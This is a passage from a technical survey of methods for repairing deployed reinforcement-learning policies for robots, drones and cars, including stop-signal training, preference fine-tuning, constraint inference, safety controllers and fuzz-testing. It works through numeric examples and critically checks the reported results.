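$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big] \Big)\right]$$

The first term penalises stops. The second penalises the new policy $\pi$ for choosing actions with different probabilities from the old policy $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is a standard measure of that difference, and $\omega$ sets the weight of this second penalty.

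For a single decision, the best solution multiplies each old probability by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a lander near the ground used to descend fast 60% of the time, descend slowly 30% and hover 10%, and the supervisor always stops a fast descent. With $\omega = 0.1$, the factor for the fast descent is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, so the lander almost never chooses it. The other two actions keep their old ratio of three to one, which gives 75% for the slow descent and 25% for hovering. Avoiding stops alone would not determine how to divide the probability between them.

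The training loop is simple:

1. The agent runs its current policy until the task ends or the supervisor stops it.
2. Each step gets a reward of −1 if the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise.
3. A variant of Q-learning updates the policy with these rewards and the old policy's action probabilities. It can reuse data from earlier rounds.

If the update in the third step treats a stop as the end of the episode, the agent loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. The researchers found that this made the policy avoid stops even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore keep the estimated value of the next state in the learning target, as if the episode had continued.

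In the experiments, an optimal policy served as the supervisor and stopped any action whose Q-value was too far below the highest. The researchers then made this supervisor less reliable.

| Supervisor | Success rate, stop signal alone | Success rate, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps too late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses a warranted stop with probability 0.99 at each step | 20% | 95% |
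| Needlessly stops about 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Needless stops do more damage than missed ones because each cuts a run short, so the agent sees less of what comes later. In another test, the supervisor also stopped landings like the expert's. RIFT found landings that neither the expert nor the old policy had shown, with a slower approach and sometimes a second attempt.

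Pronovost and colleagues prove that the solution to their objective never has a higher stop rate than the old policy. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible in general for performance on the task, because whenever more than one behaviour minimises stops, any fixed way of choosing among them is wrong for some reward. RIFT relies on the old policy having learned something useful about the task. When the researchers used an old policy that had learned only from the stop signal and succeeded in nearly half its runs, RIFT brought no meaningful improvement.

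A policy that failed after deployment usually still contains useful information about its task, which is a reason to use the method. But that information can be wrong where the environment has changed. Suppose the kitchen robot is at a counter without onion slices, and its old policy fetches a slice with probability 0.99, turns on the spot with probability 0.009 and chops an onion with probability 0.001. If the supervisor stops only the fetching, the formula for a single decision gives turning a probability of about 0.9 and chopping about 0.1. The supervisor would have to stop the turning too, and then every other useless action that the old policy preferred to chopping.

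The human effort required is also unclear, because no people took part in the experiment. Training ran for 2.5 million steps. At ten steps a second, a human supervisor would have to watch for about 69 hours.

### Sorting runs into better and worse

Watching for that long is unnecessary if recordings exist. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) repairs a policy from two small sets of recorded runs, 100 safe ones with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones. The agent never acts during the repair, so it can do no harm while learning.

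PREFINE adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method for fine-tuning language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A recorded robot run rarely has a partner that passed through exactly the same states. The program therefore takes a state and action from a recorded run and has the current policy propose an alternative action for that state. It assumes that the recorded action is better if the run was safe, and worse if the run was unsafe. With $a^+$ for the presumed better action, $a^-$ for the worse one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy before the repair, it computes

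$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}$$

This number is positive if the repair has shifted probability from the worse action to the better one. (Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, not of a shield.) The loss to minimise is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^+|s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

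where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\beta$ controls how sharply the comparison counts, and $\lambda$ weights an extra term that rewards imitation of the safe runs. At the start, the two policies are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and each comparison contributes $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the better action while halving that of the worse one. Then $\Delta = 2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$, and the contribution falls to about 0.22.

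Without the imitation term, the policy became safer, but its return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. Imitation alone was not enough, since a policy that only imitated the safe runs exceeded the cost limit on six of the twelve test tasks.

These tasks come from two simulation suites, Safety Gym and Bullet Gym. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
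|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

The repair made the policy safe on every task except CarCircle, and the average cost fell by 94%. But in Verma and colleagues' own results, the reward also fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, by about a quarter on average and by more than half on BallRun. This contradicts their claim that PREFINE maintains expert-level performance. Some loss may be unavoidable, since the fastest behaviour can itself be unsafe. The averages don't separate that loss from damage to behaviour that was already safe.

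The repair took about an hour and a half on one task, compared with more than ten hours for two competing methods. That doesn't include the work of sorting the runs, which the program did without people by using the true costs recorded in the benchmark. The original policies were trained to imitate high-reward runs rather than by reinforcement learning, though the method should work on any policy that gradient descent can adjust.

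The proposed alternatives also introduce error, because an action from the current policy may be just as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons whose cost labels contradicted each other fell from about 70% to 62% during fine-tuning on one task and from 54% to 38% on another. The method still worked, although much of its training signal was noise.

### Crowds whose members want different things

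PREFINE assumes that every label reflects the same standard. If many people supply the comparisons, some will also favour runs for reasons unrelated to safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) examines whether a shared concern for safety can still be recovered from these mixed preferences.

The obvious approach is to fit one reward model to all the comparisons and add it to the reward for the robot's task. Lin and Brown prove that this model will rank safe runs above unsafe ones if everybody cares enough about safety and the data are unlimited. But the model also learns the majority's other preferences. In one experiment, all simulated users wanted the agent to avoid certain areas, but most wanted it to stand still and a minority wanted it to move fast. The majority supplied ten times as much data. The learned reward favoured safe runs but also overrated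 standing still. Such a reward discourages movement even when the agent's task requires it, and the harm depends heavily on the weight the developer gives the learned reward.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network groups the comparisons by the type of user who seems to have made them, and the program learns a low-level policy for each type. A second policy then chooses among them at each step to maximise the reward for the new task. This second policy receives no safety signal, but it should stay safe because every behaviour it can choose comes from users who avoided danger.

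On six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a system that knew the true safety rule, with 2% and 3% as many violations as an agent that ignored safety. An equal mix of the learned reward and the task reward earned 82%, with 5% as many violations. When one group supplied most of the data, this method lost less than 0.02 in normalised reward, while the equal mix lost at least 0.1.

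The preference labels were synthetic, and when Lin and Brown flipped some of them at random, safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed. The method also builds a new policy from the crowd's behaviours rather than keeping the old one, so the new policy would lack any skill that no user's preferences covered, such as chopping an onion.

### Demonstrations

Safe demonstrations of a task don't include complaints about unsafe behavior. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraint from what the demonstrator passed up, assuming the reward is known. The algorithm trains a policy under its current guess at the constraint and compares the policy's behavior with the demonstrations. It then increases the penalty for anything the policy does that the demonstrator doesn't, and trains again.

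It is hard to infer a constraint from what people avoid, because they avoid things for more than one reason. Someone may avoid a carpet because it is off limits or because it lies in the wrong direction. A common model assumes that a demonstrator chooses among the permitted routes with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is a route's total reward. Suppose there are two routes, one across a carpet that earns 0.88 and a detour that earns 0.80. The demonstrator takes the detour 48% of the time if the carpet is permitted and always if it is forbidden. Each demonstration of the detour is therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the carpet is forbidden, and five together are about 39 times as probable.

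Now suppose a second carpet lies far out of the way, so that crossing it earns 3 less than the detour. A demonstrator would avoid it 95% of the time even if it were permitted. Five demonstrations that avoid it are only about 1.3 times as probable if it is forbidden, so they provide almost no evidence of a constraint. This becomes a problem when the deployment environment differs from the demonstrator's. For example, somebody can move the coffee machine so that the second carpet becomes a shortcut, and the policy can't tell from the demonstrations whether crossing it is allowed.

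Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) explain in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that the usual way to resolve this ambiguity is to look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. In the example, this would leave the second carpet open, whereas forbidding everything the demonstrator never did would close it along with many harmless routes.

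Their own algorithm, SafeQIL, is a compromise that uses no explicit constraint. A classifier estimates how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states but receives a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones, where training also pushes its Q-values down towards that of a matching demonstrated step. This limits the value the agent assigns to unfamiliar states while still letting it learn how to return to familiar ones.

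The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including VICRL, which, unlike SafeQIL, infers an explicit constraint. Each cell lists the reward, then the safety cost.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
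| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30% to 92%. But the human demonstrators had no violations, and no algorithm matched that on any task. SafeQIL also earned less reward than the demonstrators on three of the four tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros consider it a better compromise than VICRL, which is fair for the two car tasks, where VICRL's reward collapsed. But VICRL was clearly better on the circle task, with almost the same reward and a fifth of the cost. Neither algorithm's results would be good enough for a deployed robot. The algorithms also trained new policies, so the experiments don't show what would happen to an existing one.

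### Retraining under a learned cost

Once an algorithm has learned a cost, a policy can be trained to respect it. Learning a reward model and a cost model first and applying the constraint afterwards is the typical order in earlier work, according to Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. The second stage often uses the Lagrangian method from the first section, with the learned cost $\hat{c}$ in place of a known one. The agent trains on the reward $r - \lambda \hat{c}$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one violation. With $\hat{J}_c$ for the measured cost and $d$ for the limit, the price changes after each round of training:

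$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.1, and the robot averages five violations per episode against a limit of one. The new multiplier is 0 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, so each further violation reduces the robot's reward by 0.4.

Suppose the five violations are five carpet tiles on the robot's usual route, and a detour adds two steps, which lowers the reward by 0.08. Suppose also that the robot finds the best policy for the current penalty in every round. At a penalty of 0.4 per violation, crossing the five tiles would lower the reward by 2.0, so the robot takes the detour and has no violations. That is below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 0 again.

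| Round | Price per violation | Route | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Carpet | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Detour | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Detour | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Detour | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Detour | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | Carpet | 5 |

The policies average exactly one violation per episode over the first five rounds, which meets the limit. But no single policy in the table has that rate, and a developer who stopped training after round 6 would deploy the robot that drives on the carpet. Practical versions change the policy and the penalty more gradually, which makes the swings smaller, but the developer still has to check the final policy itself.

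Because the limit applies to an average, a robot that serves ten homes can stay within it and still commit all its violations in one home, whereas a shield with the right rule would protect every home. The average is also calculated over the training episodes. If the robot later meets carpets more often than it did in training, its violations can exceed the limit even though the policy has not changed.

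Errors in the learned cost make both problems worse, because training steers the policy toward them. Suppose there are 20 unsafe shortcuts, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for safe. The chance that it gets at least one wrong is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A policy trained to maximize reward under the learned cost will tend to find that shortcut and use it every time. The retrained policy is therefore more likely than not to be unsafe, even though the classifier correctly identifies 95% of unsafe shortcuts on average. Papadopoulos and Vouros similarly criticize constraint inference because a run's high reward can outweigh the model's uncertainty about whether some of its steps are safe.

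False alarms cause the opposite failure: the robot gives up useful behaviour that was never dangerous. A developer can turn the learned cost into a shield by blocking every action whose cost is above some threshold. This prevents the robot from accepting violations in exchange for more reward, but a false alarm now rules out a safe action completely, and the shield still allows any dangerous action that the learned cost misses.

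One remedy is to keep asking people for feedback as the policy changes. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* sends an evaluator only the runs that differ from the agent's earlier ones, and stops when nothing new appears. A newly discovered shortcut would count as new, so a person would see it before the robot had used it for long. The paper reports near-optimal performance on simulated robot tasks and driving scenarios. The method reduces the number of questions but relies on correct answers, because runs like a mislabelled one soon stop counting as new and are no longer sent for review.

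## Can the policy be corrected by fine-tuning on safe behaviour instead?

Fine-tuning on safe behaviour starts from examples, whereas most of the repairs so far start from a limit that somebody states or an algorithm infers. Developers collect cases of the right action near the failure and continue training the existing policy until it copies them. For the kitchen robot, these could be twenty recordings in which somebody steers it from the empty slice tray to a whole onion and the knife. The training is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the target output. The hard parts are finding good examples and keeping the rest of the policy intact.

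### Learning from a safety controller

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, take their examples from a safety controller, a second program that works like a shield placed after the agent. The controller needs a model $f$ of how actions change the state, and a function $h(s)$ that is zero or negative when state $s$ is safe. When the policy $\pi_\theta$ proposes an action in state $s_0$, the controller looks for a sequence of $T$ actions that satisfies

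$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad h(s_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for } t = 1,\dots,T, \qquad a_0 = \pi_\theta(s_0)$$

If such a sequence exists, the proposed action doesn't make a violation unavoidable within $T$ steps, and the controller allows it. Otherwise the controller drops the last condition, searches again with any first action allowed, and carries out the first action of the sequence it finds. If the second search also fails, the model predicts an unavoidable violation up to $T$ steps before it would happen.

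This check covers a longer period than van Waveren and colleagues' one-step shields, but a finite one, unlike the water-tank shield, which covers all future time. With a three-second horizon, it would block the tank's valve from opening at 97 litres.

Leaving the controller switched on can make a car swerve back and forth as control switches between the controller and the policy. The controller is also slow. In Zhou and colleagues' driving experiment, the policy's network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the controller took 0.39 seconds to solve its search problem. The car needs a new action every 0.03 seconds, so each check lasts as long as 13 control steps, a delay that is workable in a simulator but not in a moving car.

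The researchers therefore want a policy that seldom needs the controller. Their printed definition of policy repair contains a slip: it minimises how often the controller's output *equals* the policy's, which would reward a policy for being overridden. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and the correct form is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi^{\text{safe}}(s, \pi_\theta(s)) \neq \pi_\theta(s)\}\Big]$$

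Here $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the controller's output, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the controller overrides the policy and 0 otherwise.

The simplest algorithm, which they call naive repair, has three steps:

1. Run the policy and the controller together, recording every state and the action actually carried out.
2. If the controller never intervened, stop.
3. Otherwise, train the policy on all the recordings so far and go back to the first step.

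Confidence in the stopping rule grows with the number of runs, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The driving experiment used ten runs per round. If the runs are independent, ten without an intervention are still consistent with a true intervention rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What copying the controller costs

The controller's search has no objective beyond safety, so a sequence that nearly stops the car is as good as one that keeps it moving. A policy that copies the controller perfectly will not favour keeping the car moving either.

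Zhou and colleagues try to quantify the loss. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let a run last from step 0 to step $H$, and let $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ be the probabilities that the controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times in a run. If the original policy was optimal, they prove that the controller adds at most

$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \frac{\epsilon_3 H(H-1)}{2}$$

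to the expected cost of a run. They conclude that the added cost can grow with the square of the run's length. But a run of $H+1$ steps can never cost more than $H+1$ in total, and a run without interventions costs the same with or without the controller. The added cost is therefore at most $\epsilon_1(H+1)$, which grows only in proportion to the length. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$, that is about 10. The qualitative point still stands, since a policy that needs frequent overrides can lose a lot by learning from them.

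### Minimal deviation as the goal

Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm asks for the safe policy that differs least from the original one. Among all safe runs, it looks for those the old policy was most likely to produce. The old policy $\pi_0$ is deterministic, so on its own it would give every other run a probability of zero. The researchers therefore imagine it with a little random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each action. The log-probability of a run $\tau$ is then

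$$\log P(\tau \mid \pi_0) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \big\|a_t - \pi_0(s_t)\big\|^2$$

The most likely safe run is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from what the old policy would have done. Squaring favours small, early corrections over large, late ones. If a car needs a total steering correction of 0.6 to stay in its lane, a single correction adds 0.36 to the sum, while three corrections of 0.2 add only 0.12. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the run with three corrections is about 20 times as likely.

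The algorithm begins with naive repair, because it needs safe runs to improve on. It then solves for small changes to the states and actions in those runs that bring them closer to the old policy's behaviour while keeping every state safe according to the model. It trains the policy on the adjusted runs and applies naive repair again, in case the changes made the policy unsafe. It repeats this cycle until the difference from the old policy stops shrinking. If naive repair never produces a safe policy, the method fails.

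The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, then required the car to reach the top at a speed of no more than 0.02. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average, but always too fast. Both repair methods met the speed limit. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimal deviation raised it to 84.9, an 80% smaller increase.

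The second test was closer to a deployment failure. A policy trained on manual driving at 8 metres per second drove a car round a simulated roundabout with a patch of ice. The car skidded out of its lane, and the policy never brought it back. The safety controller used a simplified model of the car's motion because it did not have access to the simulator's real dynamics.

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps to finish |
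|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal deviation, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Minimal deviation beat both the naive repair and the live controller on every measure in the table. It took 25 rounds in addition to the five that produced the first safe policy.

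The researchers then removed the ice and tested both repaired policies on the original road, a check that van Waveren and colleagues did not report. The naively repaired car cut across the inner edge of its lane. It had learned to steer inwards where the ice used to be, and it still did so because its state includes position, speed and heading but not grip. The policy with minimal deviation stayed in the middle of the lane. This is the study's best evidence that the method preserves what the policy could already do, although it comes from one place on one roundabout.

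Like Pronovost and colleagues' method, minimal deviation is weak when the right response is something the old policy would hardly ever do. It also measures closeness to the old policy only on the runs that the repair examines, so the repaired policy can match the old one on the roundabout and still behave differently on a motorway.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, address the second problem by freezing the old policy and adding a correction that a gate switches on and off:

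$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The correction $\delta(s)$ is a trainable network. The gate $g(s)$ is 1 in recoverable states, where the old policy would eventually crash but a correction can still steer the car back to where the old policy is safe. In all other states the gate is 0 and the old policy's output is unchanged. During training, a recoverable state scores $\beta^k$ if the car gets back safely in $k$ steps, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and 0 if it crashes first. With $\beta = 0.9$, a return in three steps scores 0.73 and a return in five scores 0.59, so the correction learns to give control back to the old policy quickly.

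In theory, the edit preserves the old behaviour wherever it was safe, but neural networks estimate which states are recoverable, so the gate can open or stay shut at the wrong moment. Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated city-driving scenarios, of which the original policy failed 244. The edit repaired 117 of these (48%) but caused failures in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe, so total failures fell from 244 to 140.

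### Finding examples by search

A safety controller needs a model of the environment. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works without one, provided the environment can be run repeatedly. The paper tests the method on the video game Super Mario Bros. and on grid worlds with lava, where losing a life or entering the lava counts as a safety violation.

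A search program first plays the game by trying actions in order and backing up whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. Each point it backed up to is a dangerous state, because some continuations from there are fatal and at least one is not. These states form a test suite, in which each test replays the recorded actions up to a dangerous state and then gives control to the trained policy. The policy passes if it survives a fixed number of steps. 1% of the actions in a test are random, so a policy that only just avoids danger will sometimes fail.

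The safe examples come from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that makes many random variations of an input. Here the input is the action sequence of the successful run. The program keeps a population of 100 sequences over 50 generations. It inserts, replaces and deletes actions, joins the start of one sequence to the end of another, and favours sequences that earn a high reward or reach new states. This uses 5,000 episodes and produces many ways through the level.

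If the policy fails some tests, the program keeps only the examples that pass close to the failing states. Close means a similar horizontal position in Mario's level. Training then draws on two stores of experience, one with these examples and one with fresh runs of the unrepaired policy. The share of examples rises in a straight line from zero to one half:

$$r_i = \frac{i}{N} \times 0.5$$

where $i$ is the current training step and $N$ is the total, 200,000 in the standard setting. Each step trains on 32 experiences, so a quarter of the way through, four of the 32 are examples, and at the end 16 are. The slow rise keeps the training data from changing abruptly. The loss also contains a term that pushes the Q-value of the demonstrated action above the others. For repair, the researchers cut the weight of this term to a tenth of its usual value so that the policy would change carefully. Another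 5,000 episodes of ordinary play follow, with half of each batch still coming from the examples.

The researchers compared two rounds of this repair with 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training, starting from the same agent. The repair uses about as many episodes, with 5,000 in each round and 5,000 for fuzzing, but it requires more computation because it also includes hundreds of thousands of network updates on stored data.

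On level 3, the original agent performed poorly and ordinary training did not help. The first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because Mario now died at a spot that no test covered. The researchers added examples from around that spot, raised the weight of the imitation term and lengthened the training on stored data. After this second repair, the reward was high and the failure rate remained low. The improvement depended partly on people noticing what had gone wrong, and the episode count does not include that work.

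On level 4, the original agent already earned a good reward, and ordinary training made it less safe. The first repair fixed most of the tests that had failed but broke others, so safety got worse overall. In the second round, the agent was trained on the old and new failures together, which fixed most of them, but one of the 16 tests still failed in three of the five repeated runs. A developer who stopped after the first round and reran only the original failures would have considered the repair a success.

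The size of the reduction in failures on the lava grid is uncertain because the paper's text and bar chart don't match. According to the text, the share of failing tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, a reduction of 96%. But the chart's axis ends at 0.03, too low to show 0.16. If the starting value was 0.016, it would fit the chart, and the reduction would be 61%. The researchers' published raw data should settle the question. Either way, repair did better than ordinary training, which did not lower the failure rate.

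Zhou and colleagues repaired a neural-network policy trained by reinforcement learning four years before Tappler and colleagues published what they believed was the first discussion of repair for deep reinforcement learning.

### Checking whether the policy can use an example

An action that is safe when a search program chooses the next moves can still be a bad example for the policy. The search may jump a pit and land where only precise moves that the policy can't make will keep it alive, so the policy learns the jump and dies two steps later. *AeroRSI*, the work on drones that follow directions, tests each example for this problem. After a failed flight, the simulator returns to several moments before the end. At each one, it tries actions sampled from the policy and simple suggestions such as climbing or steering round an obstacle, then lets the current policy fly on. An action becomes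 an example only if the policy completes the flight segment in two separate attempts. Imitating the simple suggestions without this test made the policy worse, but those that passed it became the most useful examples.

The training loss in round $k$ has one part for the repairs and one for everything else:

$$L_k = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{repairs}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^*|o)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good states}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\hat a_k|o)\big]$$

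The first part of the loss trains the policy to take the verified action $a^*$ for observation $o$. The second part uses states from successful flights and trains the policy to keep taking the action $\hat a_k$ that it already chooses in each one. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The loss doesn't penalise the failed action, because that action may be right in many other states.

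Three rounds of fine-tuning raised the success rate from 46.4% to 67.5% and halved the number of collisions. Repeated rounds were necessary because a flight ends at its first failure, so later failures appear only after the first is fixed. For example, a drone that has learned to clear the first building can then hit the second.

The same experiments show that regressions are hard to count. When the researchers evaluated one policy twice, about a quarter of the routes had a different outcome, although the overall success rate moved by no more than about two points. If the changes were evenly split between the two directions, roughly one route in eight went from success to failure without any repair. In a random environment, testing both policies on the same routes, as the first section recommends, therefore requires several runs of each route.

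*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) starts its corrections from the state in which the robot got stuck. It leaves the steps that led there out of the training data, since the policy would otherwise learn to repeat its own mistakes. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), also for robots, creates extra failures by slightly changing observed ones in simulation, then trains on equal parts corrections and original demonstrations to limit forgetting. Zhou and colleagues could not have mixed in original demonstrations, because they assume that the original training data are gone.

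### Repairing failures before they happen

The methods above wait for a failure or search around one successful run. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, look for failures across everything that could vary in the environment, such as wind, obstacles or the behaviour of other cars, and repair the policy against a whole set of them at once. They write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $J$ for the cost of a run, which counts as a failure above a threshold $J^*$. With $w$ for the environmental conditions, they sample likely failures from

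$$p_{\text{failure}}(w) \;\propto\; p_0(w)\; e^{-[J^* - J(\theta, w)]_+}$$

The factor $p_0(w)$ is the probability of the conditions $w$ in ordinary use. The brackets $[x]_+$ stand for $x$ if it is positive and roughly zero otherwise, so the exponential is about 1 when the run fails and shrinks as the run gets safer. The sample can include a strong gust that makes the drone crash or a common breeze that nearly does, but it will seldom include a hurricane, because hurricanes almost never occur.

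Given $n$ sampled failures $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the program samples repaired policies from

$$p_{\text{repair}}(\theta) \;\propto\; p_0(\theta;\theta_0)\; e^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [J(\theta, w_i) - J^*]_+}$$

- The first factor is largest at the original parameters $\theta_0$ and falls with distance from them, so it favours small changes.
- $J(\theta, w_i) - J^*$ is the amount by which the candidate policy exceeds the failure threshold under condition $w_i$.
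- The sum averages this excess over the sampled failures, and the exponential turns a large average excess into a low probability.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and there are three failures. Candidate A has costs of 12, 9 and 15, an average excess of 7/3, so its second factor is 0.097. Candidate B has costs of 10.5, 9 and 9, an average excess of 1/6, so its second factor is 0.85. If the first factor is a normal distribution, with A one standard deviation from the original policy and B two, its value is 0.61 for A and 0.14 for B. The products are 0.059 for A and 0.115 for B, so the program is about twice as likely to pick B, although B changes the policy more.

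The program alternates between the two formulas, sampling repaired policies and then new failures of those policies, because the old failures are of little use for testing a policy that has learned to avoid them. It multiplies both exponents by a number that rises from 0 towards 1, so the search starts with ordinary conditions and gradually concentrates on failures. This helps it find several kinds of failure instead of returning to the worst one, to which a policy could overfit.

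Dawson and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that drives using a depth camera. In 1,000 simulated runs, repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. On the real car, the rate fell from 25% (five of 20 runs) to 5% (one of 20). The researchers call this a fivefold improvement, but the comparison rests on only six failures. If both policies were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the repaired policy's favour about 9% of the time. The original policy also failed nearly six times as often on the real car as in simulation, so the simulator didn't capture everything that made the real car fail. The researchers list loose cables and dropped data packets among the failures their method cannot predict, because their simulators don't include them.

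The repair can also make the policy more cautious. In the simulated highway task, where the car is supposed to overtake two others, the repaired policy avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. The published measures are failure rates and costs, so they do not show how often the repaired car still overtakes.

Keeping the repaired network's weights close to the original ones also doesn't guarantee its original performance. According to *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), even subtle changes to the weights can make a network's behaviour deviate significantly. Zhou and colleagues' measure compares actions instead, which is closer to what a user would notice.

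### When examples are enough

Developers who fine-tune on examples must still specify what counts as a failure, unless a person demonstrates the right action. Zhou and colleagues need the function $h$, Tappler and colleagues need a list of unsafe outcomes, and RADIUM needs a cost and a threshold. All of them use this criterion to produce or select the training data, but the repaired policies do not use it in deployment.

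Leaving the rule out at run time helped on the icy roundabout, where the live controller slowed the car to 1.2 metres per second, while the fine-tuned policy stayed above 5 and kept closer to the middle of the lane. But run-time rules can also improve performance. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applied rules to a trained PAC-Man agent while it played. The agent's average score rose by 20% to 52% across six versions of the game, while extended training barely changed it. The comparison favoured the rules because the method kept only those that raised the score, and the extended training was ordinary training rather than training on examples aimed at the agent's weaknesses.

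Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour is a reasonable choice if something can produce the right action, the policy's input distinguishes the failing situation from the ones it already handles, and an occasional repeat of the failure is tolerable. The case of the missing onion slices meets all three conditions if the robot can see whether there are slices. The training data should then also include kitchens that have slices, or the robot may start chopping onions there too.

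The carpet is a better case for an explicit rule. Twenty examples of driving round one carpet teach the robot a route, but whether it avoids a different carpet in the hall depends on how its network generalises. A rule covers every carpet the robot can recognise. A shield is also easier to remove than a learned detour, which takes more training to undo.

When even one violation would be serious, test runs without violations are not enough evidence, and fine-tuning needs a safeguard. The simplest is to leave the safety controller running after the repair. It simulates the policy's next $T$ steps and starts the slow search only if they look unsafe, so it searches less often as the policy improves. However, at 0.0003 seconds per action, simulating even 100 steps takes all of the 0.03 seconds available in the driving experiment. Other methods combine examples with proof. *VESPA* (2026) starts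 training episodes in the regions where a verifier found that the policy would break its constraint. *SafeAdapt* (2026) restricts updates to parameters for which the policy remains safe. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) seeks a proof for both the repaired situations and those that already worked.

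## Can a repair be guaranteed to hold?

A developer who calls a repaired policy safe may be making any of three claims:

- Tests found no failure. Somebody ran the policy in a number of situations, and it broke no rule in any of them.
- No failure is possible in a stated region under a stated model. A proof covers every state in the region, provided the environment behaves as the model describes.
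- The policy will not fail in the world.

Most of the fine-tuned policies in the previous section, including the Mario agents that Tappler and colleagues repaired with fuzz-testing, are supported only by test results. Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank shield is supported by a proof about a model. The proof applies to the real world only if the model fits it, which has to be checked by observation. But a proof covers states that nobody thought to test.

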